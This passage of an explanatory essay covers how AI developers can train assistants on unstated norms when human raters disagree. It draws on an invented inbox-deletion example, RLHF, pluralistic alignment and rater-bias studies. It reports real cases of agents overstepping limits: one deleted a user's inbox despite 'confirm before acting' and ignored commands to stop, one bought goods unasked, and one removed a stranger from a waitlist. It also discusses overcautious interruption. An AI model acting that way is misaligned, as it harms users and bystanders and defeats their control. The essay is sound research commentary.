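# Training AI models on unstated social norms when human raters disagree

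## The problem: an expectation that is obvious to some people and absent for others

AI developers train assistants partly on the judgements of raters, people who evaluate what a model wrote or did. Many of these judgements concern expectations that nobody stated. For example, hardly any user tells an assistant not to forward private letters to strangers, but almost everyone would agree that it shouldn't. In other cases, some raters find an expectation obvious while others deny that it existed. The developer then has to decide what the model should learn from the disagreement.

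Suppose a user tells an AI assistant with access to an email account to "clear out my inbox", and the assistant permanently deletes several hundred old newsletters. Of ten raters who review this, four say the request obviously implied that the assistant should ask before permanently deleting anything, and six say there was no such expectation. If the four are right, the assistant overreached by doing something the user wouldn't have allowed without being asked, but if the six are right, stopping to ask would have been overcautious because the user was content for it to go ahead.

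In a similar real incident in February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to "Confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox (Fortune, 2026). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that her commands to stop had no effect and that she lost more than 200 emails before she could reach her computer and end the process. Unlike the user in the invented example, Yue had stated the rule, so raters would have little to disagree about.

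### What an unstated norm is

An unstated norm is an expectation about conduct that nobody has put into words but that at least some people think applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms more broadly, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. It adds that these rules can guide behaviour without being codified, and one of its examples is how close to stand to someone in conversation.

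Most philosophers require more than "at least some people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents two influential accounts. In Cristina Bicchieri's account, people comply with a norm when they believe that enough of the group follows it in a certain type of situation, and that enough of the group expects them to follow it too. Brennan and colleagues require that a significant proportion of the group hold the relevant attitude, and that a significant proportion know that the attitude is common. Four raters in ten don't clearly meet either standard, because it is debatable whether 40% is "significant" and the four may not know how many people share their view. Bicchieri's account also partly explains the split. People rarely know how many others follow a norm, so they form different beliefs about the number, and they differ on how many would be enough.

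The looser definition is more useful for training because it doesn't settle in advance which group of raters is right.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that designers give AI systems to contracts, which almost never cover every contingency and so leave some expectations unstated. In the paper's example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties presumably did not intend delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Culture and law supply the missing terms between people, and the paper proposes building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. This works best when people share an understanding of what the missing term is, but in the inbox case, ten competent people gave different answers.

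Tests of AI systems tend to avoid this difficulty. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) study requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, similar to the inbox, the request "Delete old documents to free up space" tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. Their reviewers had to agree unanimously on a scenario before it entered the test. This rule suits a test that needs a clear pass or fail, but it leaves out the cases on which people disagree.

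### What a rater may be disagreeing about

A rater who reports that "no such expectation existed" may mean that there is no norm against permanently deleting mail without asking, that the norm covers only mail someone might want again and not old newsletters, or that the norm applied but wasn't obvious enough that the assistant should have known it.

Suppose that, in the same invented example, an interviewer goes back to the six raters who saw no expectation. Two of them think people have no general norm about deletion. Three accept the norm but think it doesn't cover newsletters. One thinks the norm applied but that nothing in the request would have alerted the assistant to it. No rater has changed their mind, but the interviews show that eight of the ten accept the norm, five think it applies to newsletters, and four think it was obvious. A developer who records only "6 to 4 against" could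 teach the model that permanent deletion is generally fine, which eight of the raters reject.

Courts have also had to decide when an unstated term is obvious. In the UK Supreme Court case *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015), a tenant had paid its rent in advance, ended the lease partway through the period, and wanted the remainder back, though the lease had no express term requiring a refund. The judges held that a court will imply a term only if the contract needs it to work commercially or if it is "so obvious that it goes without saying". When a court considers what the parties would have agreed, it asks what reasonable people in their position would have agreed. It will not imply a term merely because the term seems fair or because the parties would have accepted it if someone had suggested it.

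That last point applies to the inbox example. Most users would probably have said yes if the assistant had offered to check before deleting anything permanently, but by the court's standard this doesn't show that the request already contained the condition. So a rater who considers what the user would have liked can disagree with a rater who considers what went without saying, even if they agree on every fact. The judges disagreed too. The High Court found for the tenant, then the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court found against it. The Supreme Court's ruling settled the case, but a panel of raters has no higher authority to settle its disagreements.

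### How human judgements enter training

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Human judgements come in afterwards, in roughly four steps.

1. People write or approve good responses, or attach labels such as "acceptable" and "overreach" to existing ones. The model learns to imitate the responses or predict the labels.
2. Raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one.
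3. The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a score.
4. The assistant produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Steps 2 to 4 are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to alignment. The paper points out that developers often run RLHF on aggregated preferences, and so may build into the model a consensus that the people concerned do not share.

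A split can vanish at two points in this process. The obvious one comes before training, if the developer merges ten judgements into one. The other is the optimisation in step 4, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose the developer keeps all ten judgements as comparisons, with six raters preferring "delete" and four preferring "ask first". A common formula for reward models, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

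P(delete preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of delete − score of ask))

For this probability to equal 0.6, deletion must score about 0.41 higher than asking. At a 9 to 1 split, the gap would be about 2.2. The size of the gap therefore reflects how much the raters disagreed. But step 4 pushes the assistant towards whichever response scores higher, and deletion scores higher in both cases. Developers usually limit this push with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak enough, the assistant will delete nearly every time, whether the raters split 6 to 4 or 9 to 1.

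*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods such as RLHF implicitly fit a model to the "average" human preference and treat variation between people as noise.

Comparisons also make it unclear what the raters meant. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI systems that shop for their users, distinguishes how well a choice fits a user's preferences from whether the user authorised it, since a system can pick the right item and still overreach by buying it. Likewise, the inbox's owner might be glad the newsletters are gone and still think the assistant should have asked first. Raters' answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded.

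### Three things a model could learn from the split

The simplest training target is the majority label, the answer that most raters gave, which the developer treats as the truth. Here the majority label is "no norm", so the newsletters enter the training data as an acceptable deletion, indistinguishable from a case on which all ten raters agreed. This makes most sense if there is one right answer and the dissenters missed it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, gives two reasons to doubt this. On complex tasks the true experts may be in the minority, and some items have several valid readings. The research it covers is mostly about labels for text, such as whether a comment is toxic. Both reasons seem to apply to judgements about conduct too, though that is an inference.

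A distributional target preserves the share of raters who gave each answer. The inbox case gets a soft label, 0.4 for "norm" and 0.6 for "no norm", and the model learns to predict those proportions. Xu and Jurgens see the field moving in this direction. The 0.4 means that four in ten raters saw a norm, but it is easy to misread as everyone feeling a weak one. To decide what to do, the assistant needs a further rule that weighs the harm of acting wrongly against the inconvenience of asking.

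Under the most cautious interpretation, a norm is real if any rater, or any sizeable minority, sees it. Four in ten is a sizeable minority on most views, so the inbox case is labelled "norm" and the assistant learns to ask. This assumes that ignoring a real expectation does more damage than following an imaginary one, which is plausible for permanent deletion but much less so for moving newsletters to an archive folder, where a few clicks can undo a mistake.

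Changes in the raters' opinions also affect the targets differently. If two of the six raters who saw no norm joined the four who objected, the majority label would flip from "no norm" to "norm", the soft label would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the most cautious reading would not change. If three of the four dropped their objection instead, the majority label would not change and the soft label would fall to 0.1. The most cautious reading would then depend on whether the developer's rule was "any rater" or "any sizeable minority".

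### Pluralistic alignment

The choice between these targets is part of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that reflect differing human values and judgements instead of one merged view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers; the name comes from the political-science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable. If someone asked such a model whether "clear out my inbox" permits permanent deletion, it would set out both readings. Steerable pluralism means adapting faithfully to a chosen perspective, so that a user or an employer could select the careful reading and get it consistently. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a reference population gives it. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write this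 last form as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people whose judgements count. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of people in the group who give it.

The distributional target is this third form, applied to training labels. If an assistant also followed it as a rule for conduct, it would delete without asking for six users in ten, chosen at random, and ask the other four first. Sorensen and colleagues caution that such randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Separating prediction from conduct avoids this problem, because a model can accurately estimate that 40% of people would object and still do the same thing every time.

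Defining g also requires choosing which larger population the ten raters represent, and they represent it only roughly. Even if they were a random sample, a result of four in ten would be compatible with anything from about 17% to 69% of that population seeing the norm. Matching the overall share can also conceal large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the combined figure of 50%.

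Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to framing the problem in terms of aggregates, because each user sees a single response, not a distribution. They are writing about conversation, where a model can represent many views across its users while agreeing with each person. The point applies at least as strongly to the owner of the inbox, who either still has the newsletters or doesn't.

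### Why the choice weighs more when a model acts

A written answer can present more than one view. If the user had only asked how to clear out an inbox, the model could have mentioned that some people prefer archiving to deleting and left the choice to the user. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, has to choose one action for each newsletter, whether that is deleting it, archiving it, leaving it alone or asking the user.

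Mistakes are also harder to fix when a model takes actions. Wang and colleagues, who classified failures from 695 documented incidents, observe that people can correct or retract an output, whereas an action may destroy what was needed to undo it. One of their categories, "boundary violation", covers agents that go beyond what the user understood they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. This definition depends on the user's understanding, so a vote among ten strangers is at best evidence of where the boundary is. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not restore their place.

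Users can partly protect themselves. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, advises them to state before delegating which operations the agent may perform and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer these limits. This is good advice for anyone who foresees the danger, but someone who has never thought about the difference between archiving and permanent deletion has no reason to mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would add that no list of instructions covers everything.

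Raters answer explicit questions about whether some conduct was acceptable, and a model trained on their answers may become good at answering such questions. *NormAct* (2026), a test for agents that plan physical actions, starts from the observation that judging a norm on request does not show whether a system will apply it unprompted during an ordinary task. A model could give the right verdict on the inbox case when asked, whatever that verdict is, and still handle the newsletters wrongly when asked only to clear them out.

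## Collecting judgements about a norm nobody stated

Ten people may split quite differently on "Would you mind losing these newsletters?" than on "Should the assistant have known to check first?" Besides choosing the question, the developer has to decide which answers to offer, whether to tell raters the outcome, and how many people to ask from which population.

### Personal approval and guesses about other people

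A rater who never rereads newsletters may not mind losing several hundred of them but still believe that most people would expect a warning. This rater would count against the norm if asked about personal approval, but in favour of it if asked about other people.

Survey designers often don't specify which of these they want. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) asked 555 people how appropriate 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, would be in 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview and a church. Each participant rated ten behaviours in five situations on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings for each combination of behaviour and situation.

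Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reused these ratings in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They argue that each rating is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard, not a statement of taste. If they are right, some of the people who give different ratings are mistaken about that standard, whereas different statements of taste could all be correct. The wording of the question doesn't settle which of the two participants were giving.

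The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each pair. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages (R² = 0.89) and were typically off by 0.68 points on the ten-point scale. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the averages than that. GPT-5 later reached an R² of 0.91, but its typical error was slightly larger, at 0.81 points.

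This comparison favours the model, because only the model was given the task of predicting the average. Suppose half the raters give a behaviour 3 and the other half give it 7. The average is 5, so every rater is two points away from it, while a model that answers 5 gets a perfect score even though nobody chose that rating. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ and suggest giving people the prediction task as well.

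### What the average leaves out

An average of 4.5 could come from 40 people who all answered 4 or 5, or from 20 who answered 0 and 20 who answered 9. Only the second case is a split. Strimling and colleagues don't report how widely the ratings spread for each pair, but they do give standard errors, which make a rough estimate possible:

standard deviation ≈ standard error × √(number of ratings)

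The median standard error was 0.32, so with about 40 ratings the typical standard deviation was around 2 points. The largest standard error, 0.53, implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have given about 2.9, so on the most disputed pairs the answers probably clustered towards the two ends. The smallest standard error, 0.04, means that on some pairs nearly everyone gave the same rating.

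GPT-4.5 estimated only the average for each pair, so its score doesn't show whether it could tell the disputed pairs from the settled ones. A developer who wants a distributional target needs to know which pairs are disputed.

The model also made some large mistakes about the averages. It rated reading in church at 2.73, while the human average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted this as someone absorbed in a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, and GPT-5 rated it too high. Across all 555 pairs, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. If a developer used several models as a substitute panel, the models' errors would therefore only partly cancel out.

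### Why both sides can find their reading obvious

A rater who calls a norm obvious is claiming that other people see it too. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading, a bias called false consensus. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson tested for it in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), using two kinds of insurance dispute on which real courts had reached opposite conclusions.

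The researchers recruited 120 people queuing at a park concession stand, in return for a $2 donation to charity. Half read about workers who fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and had to say whether "pollution" caused the harm. The other half read about a house shaken by a nearby explosion, and had to say whether "earth movement" caused the damage. Each participant then estimated how many of 100 people answering the same questions would agree with them. A "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay in one version of each story and did not have to pay in the other, but this made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers also gave the second version to 64 judges at a conference.

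| Group and story | Answer | Share who gave it | Average share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The remaining participants answered "can't decide". Among laypeople who read the pollution story, both camps believed they were in a majority of more than 60%, but they could not both be right. Only four of 33 judges saw pollution, but on average they expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree. The judges who saw no earth movement also guessed about 70%, as most of the judges did, and happened to belong to a majority of about that size. Including the undecided, laypeople overestimated agreement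 by 19 points on one story and 24 on the other, and judges by 26 and 15. Most participants were at least moderately confident in their answers.

Some of this overestimation may be sensible. A rater who knows only their own opinion has one piece of evidence, and it supports their own side. If every level of agreement seemed equally likely beforehand, their best estimate would be that two-thirds of people agree with them, which is close to what many participants said. That estimate will be too high when people are evenly split and too low when nearly everyone agrees.

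Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger replication, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. They recruited 1,380 people and wrote clear and controversial versions of 46 insurance scenarios. On the controversial versions, people overestimated agreement by about 15 points on average, with wide variation between scenarios. They slightly underestimated it in some cases where most people agreed. Only 72% of answers were "no" for the versions the researchers had written to be clearly outside the policy, and the researchers remark that they had probably shown some false consensus themselves. A developer who picks "clear" examples by intuition could also overestimate how many people will agree on them.

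Warning raters about false consensus bias is unlikely to remove it. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Krueger and Clement told students about the bias, but the students' estimates still showed it.

It is more useful to ask each rater what share of people would say the same. Suppose the four raters who saw an obvious norm in the inbox case each predict that 75% of people would agree, when only 40% would. Their "obvious" then shows how strongly they hold the view, not how widely others recognise the norm. If they had predicted 40%, they would have known they were in a minority and could hardly claim that anyone would have known to ask.

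The estimates can't replace the raters' own answers, though, and a language model may not be able to supply those answers either. Waldon and colleagues tested whether a language model of the time could predict how far people would agree on each scenario. Its predictions were unreliable without examples, and they improved after it saw some of the human data but were still not good. Newer models may predict agreement better, but predicting an average accurately is not evidence of that.

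Legal scholars draw different lessons from this kind of disagreement. Solan and colleagues advise judges to treat conflicting rulings by other courts as a sign that the wording is ambiguous. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes asking a large representative sample and adopting the meaning that a majority supports. This is close to using a majority label, whereas Solan and colleagues treat the disagreement itself as information.

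### Paying raters to match one another

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to ask about a shared norm without relying on raters to set aside their own taste. Raters read about a situation and rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. Raters earn nothing extra for reporting their own taste unless others share it. Since everyone is trying to guess what everyone else will say, a widely recognised norm gives them an answer to converge on.

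One test of this method used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard game, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In a "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the decider can give or take. Either game can end with $8 for the decider and $2 for the stranger. The 199 raters most often called this outcome "somewhat inappropriate" when the decider had given $2, but "very inappropriate" when the decider had taken $3. The ratings also helped predict how other people played for real money. Those players behaved as if acting appropriately instead of inappropriately was worth roughly $5 to them.

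Raters can split even when they are trying to agree. In the bully version, 36% said that giving the stranger everything was very inappropriate and 38% said it was very appropriate. The average rating was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which looks like indifference even though most raters chose one of the extremes.

The method has a serious drawback for training data. If a rater would mind losing the newsletters but suspects that most people wouldn't, the bonus rewards them for hiding their objection. A panel that would have split 6 to 4 might then report 9 to 1. The method therefore suits questions about what anyone would know but is a poor way to find out how many people would mind.

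It may also hide differences between the person affected and an onlooker. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in a follow-up also titled *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found much the same norms in all three roles. This is encouraging for developers, who usually have to rely on onlookers. But the raters were trying to identify a shared norm about dividing money, and the owner of an inbox may still object to a deletion that a stranger would accept.

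Raters also need to know whose ratings they are trying to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked people born in and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality. Participants' ratings changed depending on which group they had to match. A question like "What would most people say?" therefore needs to specify which people.

### The answers on offer and what raters know

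Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because raters trying to match each other's answers might have chosen it just because it was in the middle. Without one, though, undecided raters have to pick a side. Solan and colleagues allowed "can't decide", and 13% of laypeople chose it for one story and 20% for the other. A yes-or-no question would have counted these people as yes or no and made the split look sharper than it was.

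In the inbox case, a developer might offer "ask first" as the midpoint of a scale from deleting the newsletters to leaving them alone. Some raters would then choose it because they think the request called for a question, and others because they can't make up their minds. Asking is also an action in its own right, and it interrupts the user. It is clearer to have raters judge permanent deletion, archiving and asking separately, with "can't say" available for each. The number of points on the scale also affects what a model can learn from the answers.

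Raters may judge an action differently if they know its outcome. Suppose one of the deleted newsletters contained a discount code that the user later wanted. A rater who knows this might call the deletion an overreach, even if nothing in the request or the mailbox suggested the user would want the code. A lucky outcome could also make a careless deletion seem fine. Krupka and Weber follow the common view that norms govern actions, not outcomes, which suggests showing raters only what the assistant could have known when it acted. The developer can reveal the outcome afterwards and ask about the harm separately, since an assistant also needs to learn which mistakes do serious harm.

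### How many raters, and from where

Ten raters give only a rough idea of how a population divides, and even 40 may not be enough to show which side is the majority. If 16 of 40 see a norm, the share of the population that sees it could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. With 40 of 100 the range is about 31% to 50%, so it takes roughly a hundred raters to distinguish a 40% minority from an even split. Few developers can afford that many for every example. They could ask a handful of people about each case and add raters where the answers conflict, although a small first panel will sometimes agree by chance.

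Adding more raters won't help if they come from the wrong population. Among those who read the same version of the pollution story, 13 of 30 laypeople answered "yes", compared with 4 of 33 judges. A panel of professionals would have made the question look fairly settled, even though it divided the public.

Demographic balance within one country may matter less for some norms. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* compared men with women, older with younger people, graduates with non-graduates, and liberals with conservatives. The groups' average ratings for the 37 behaviours correlated at 0.97 or higher. However, each average covers all 15 situations, so it could hide differences between groups in particular situations. Members of a group can also disagree with each other even when the group averages match. The study covered familiar behaviour such as eating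 and shouting, and people have had far less time to develop common expectations about what an AI agent may delete.

Differences between countries are larger, and language models tend to understate them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Writing the prompts in local languages helped only modestly.

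When the researchers named no society, the models' answers most resembled their answers for the United States and other English-speaking countries. The models also rated behaviour as somewhat less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If this tendency extends to judgements about AI agents, model-generated labels would tend to be overcautious. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students, but results for students alone were almost identical.

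Replacing raters with a model could also erase their disagreement. In *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024), four models answered everyday dilemmas in the role of 40 different students. GPT-4 made the same choice for all 40 in three of the four dilemmas. When the models were assigned a choice and asked how many people would agree, each showed false consensus on three of the four dilemmas. These models are now old, but before using a newer one, a developer should check that it can reproduce a disagreement already measured in people.

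### Earlier collections of norms

Developers can start from existing datasets. Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes et al., 2020) contains about 292,000 short statements about everyday conduct. Annotators estimated how many people would agree with a statement, so the data on disagreement consists partly of guesses about other people's views, which false consensus could distort. Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes from an online forum whose members vote on who was in the wrong. It includes the division of votes, so a model could learn that a case was contested, but the voters chose to take part and may not represent anyone else.

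NormBank (Ziems et al., 2023) attaches conditions to each norm, such as the setting and the roles of the people involved, so that judgements that seem to conflict can each hold in different circumstances. This helps when raters imagined different situations, but it doesn't resolve the inbox example if all ten raters pictured the same newsletters and still disagreed.

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, argue that the fixed answer options in such datasets can leave out the conditions on which a good answer depends. They built a dataset from 3,023 dilemmas that listeners had sent to a Danish radio programme, and recorded what a panel of usually three guests advised for and against. The panels made an average of about eight suggestions per dilemma, including some that a questionnaire writer might never have offered. The researchers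 treat the panel's advice as a broad consensus. That seems generous for so few people, and they acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air.

### A wording for the inbox example

A developer could show raters this description, without saying whether the user later missed anything:

*A user asked an AI assistant to "clear out my inbox". The assistant permanently deleted several hundred old newsletters without asking first.*

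Raters would then answer three questions in this order:

1. If this were your inbox, would you mind that the assistant did not ask first? (Yes / No / Can't say)
2. Whatever you would want yourself, would anyone reading this request have known to ask before permanently deleting newsletters? (Yes / No / Can't say)
3. If 100 other users of AI assistants answered question 2, how many would give the same answer as you? (0 to 100)

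Raters should earn a bonus for accuracy only on the third question, so that they gain nothing by changing their first two answers to match the crowd. That question names the group raters should have in mind, and the developer would need to recruit people from that group to check the raters' estimates.

A rater who answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has a preference that they don't expect a stranger to guess. A rater who gives the reverse answers recognises a norm that they don't personally care about. In the invented panel of ten, five raters thought that the norm covered newsletters, but one of them saw nothing in the request to alert the assistant. If only those five would mind the deletion, the panel would split 5 to 5 on the first question and 6 to 4 against the norm on the second.

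## Finding out why the raters disagree

The developer can't decide what to train on from the 6 to 4 split in the inbox case alone. The four raters who saw a norm may have skimmed the description and thought the assistant had deleted personal letters. In that case nobody disagrees about newsletters, and a soft label of 0.4 would teach the model a disagreement that doesn't exist. But if the four read carefully and would give the same answer next month, a majority label would keep the model from learning that people disagree about the case.

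Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreements about the safety of AI outputs by three causes: raters misunderstood or mishandled the task, the written policy was ambiguous, or raters hold different values. A taxonomy described in *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) also lists missing information. All four can occur in the inbox case, and each needs a different response.

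### Repair, rewrite, add context or preserve

A rater who misread the task hasn't given an opinion about the case. The developer should repair the task, for example by making the word "newsletters" harder to miss, and ask again. A comprehension question is a safer way to find misreadings than looking for odd answers, because it has a right answer whatever the rater thinks of the norm. Removing raters who give odd answers would also remove honest dissenters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, included a control question in a survey about which questions to an AI system call for a subjective or value-based answer. Six of 86 participants failed it. The other 80 still agreed only slightly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

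Raters may also understand the case but differ over what the developer is asking. If the guideline is to flag any deletion that the user "did not authorise", some raters will look for explicit permission and others will accept implied permission. The developer should then rewrite the guideline. The user's request, "clear out my inbox", is vague too, but the developer should leave it unchanged because future users will also write this way and the assistant will have to cope with it.

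Sometimes the raters disagree because they are missing a fact. Some may assume that the mail provider can restore deleted messages for a month, and others that the newsletters are gone for good. If the assistant could have found out before acting, the developer should add the answer to the description. If it couldn't, the developer should state in the description that nobody knew whether the mail was recoverable, so that all ten raters judge the action under the same uncertainty.

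Raters who agree on the question and the facts can still disagree on the answer. Some care more about keeping control of their records, and others care more about not being interrupted. They may also come from workplaces with different customs about deleting mail. These answers don't need correcting, so the developer should keep each rater's answers separate, along with any background information the rater has agreed to share.

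Rater error is probably not the main cause of most disagreements. In a study of diverging preferences cited by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) in *Position*, Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences between AI responses. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of these cases. The raters were comparing written answers, though, so the proportion may be different for actions.

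### Inferring the rule each rater follows

The most direct way to find out why raters disagree is to ask them for their reasons, but this takes time, and people sometimes invent explanations after the fact. Oesterling and colleagues instead use a rater's labels to infer the rule the rater seems to follow. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it in four steps.

1. They make a list of concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of user requests and AI responses. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related items, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which left 483 concepts.
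2. They mark which concepts appear in each text. Software that compares meanings selects about ten per text. A mark records that the text mentions a weapon, for instance, and leaves open whether the mention is harmful.
3. They fit a simple rule to each rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present. Another lists combinations, such as "A and B, or C". Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it.
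4. They compare the rules and look for concepts or combinations that one rater's rule uses and another's doesn't.

In an inbox version, one rater's rule might be "permanent deletion and no prior question", and another's might be "permanent deletion and no prior question and personal letter". Comparing them would show that the second rater accepts the norm but doesn't extend it to newsletters. Interviews could reveal the same thing, but the rules come from labels the developer already has. Each rater would need to have labelled many cases, though.

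The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the weighted rules correctly predicted 73% to 82% of a model's labels on new texts, and the combination rules 71% to 83%. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%. The abstract's figure of more than 80% fits only three of the five models on BeaverTails. Rules fitted to BeaverTails' original human labels reached about 90%, but those are a single set of labels for the whole dataset, so none of these figures measures how well a rule predicts an individual person's labels.

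Any two of the model raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts, so a fitted rule differed from its own rater about as often as two raters differed from each other, or more often. A difference between two rules could therefore come from the fitting rather than from the raters.

Two other checks are more reassuring. In one, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered this difference from the labels alone. In the other, they took texts that a rater had called unsafe and had GPT-4o edit out the features that the rule relied on. If the rule had identified what mattered to the rater, the rater's label should change too. The rule's label matched the rater's on a majority of the edited texts. However, GPT-4o sometimes only added a disclaimer that the content was fictional. A developer could try the same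 check on people by changing "permanently deleted" to "archived" and seeing whether the four raters still object.

### What the rules revealed about human raters

The researchers then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Many of the users were deliberately provocative, but the raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. The researchers drew up a new list of concepts, including "model: asks a follow-up question", and compared each person's rule with one fitted to safety experts' labels.

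Some raters misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot responded harmlessly. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a follow-up question that invited the user to continue. The experts considered these responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think that the objections have merit and that the policy was unclear.

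They also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters considered unsafe and raters with a high school education or less considered safe. For most groups, they found rules that identified responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's decisions.

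The Mount Everest response was also a change of subject. The researchers explain objections to changing the subject by an unclear policy in one part of the paper and by differing priorities between groups in another. They acknowledge that these causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. In the inbox case, defining "authorise" as explicit permission would make the guideline clearer, but it would also decide the matter in favour of the four. We can't tell from the fitted rules which cause is at work, because they describe what raters disagree about, not why.

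### Rewriting rules until judges agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of reducing disagreement over vague rules. The Princeton-led team adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude model. Five openly available language models then judged whether AI responses in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, followed the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested.

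The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges answers "yes", then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the raters are unanimous, 0.72 when they split 4 to 1, and 0.97 when they split 3 to 2. A 6 to 4 split among ten raters also gives 0.97.

In the first experiment, the researchers left the rules unchanged and told all five judges to use the same interpretive strategy. They adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, such as keeping to the literal words, following the rule's purpose, or treating a list as complete. The table shows average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

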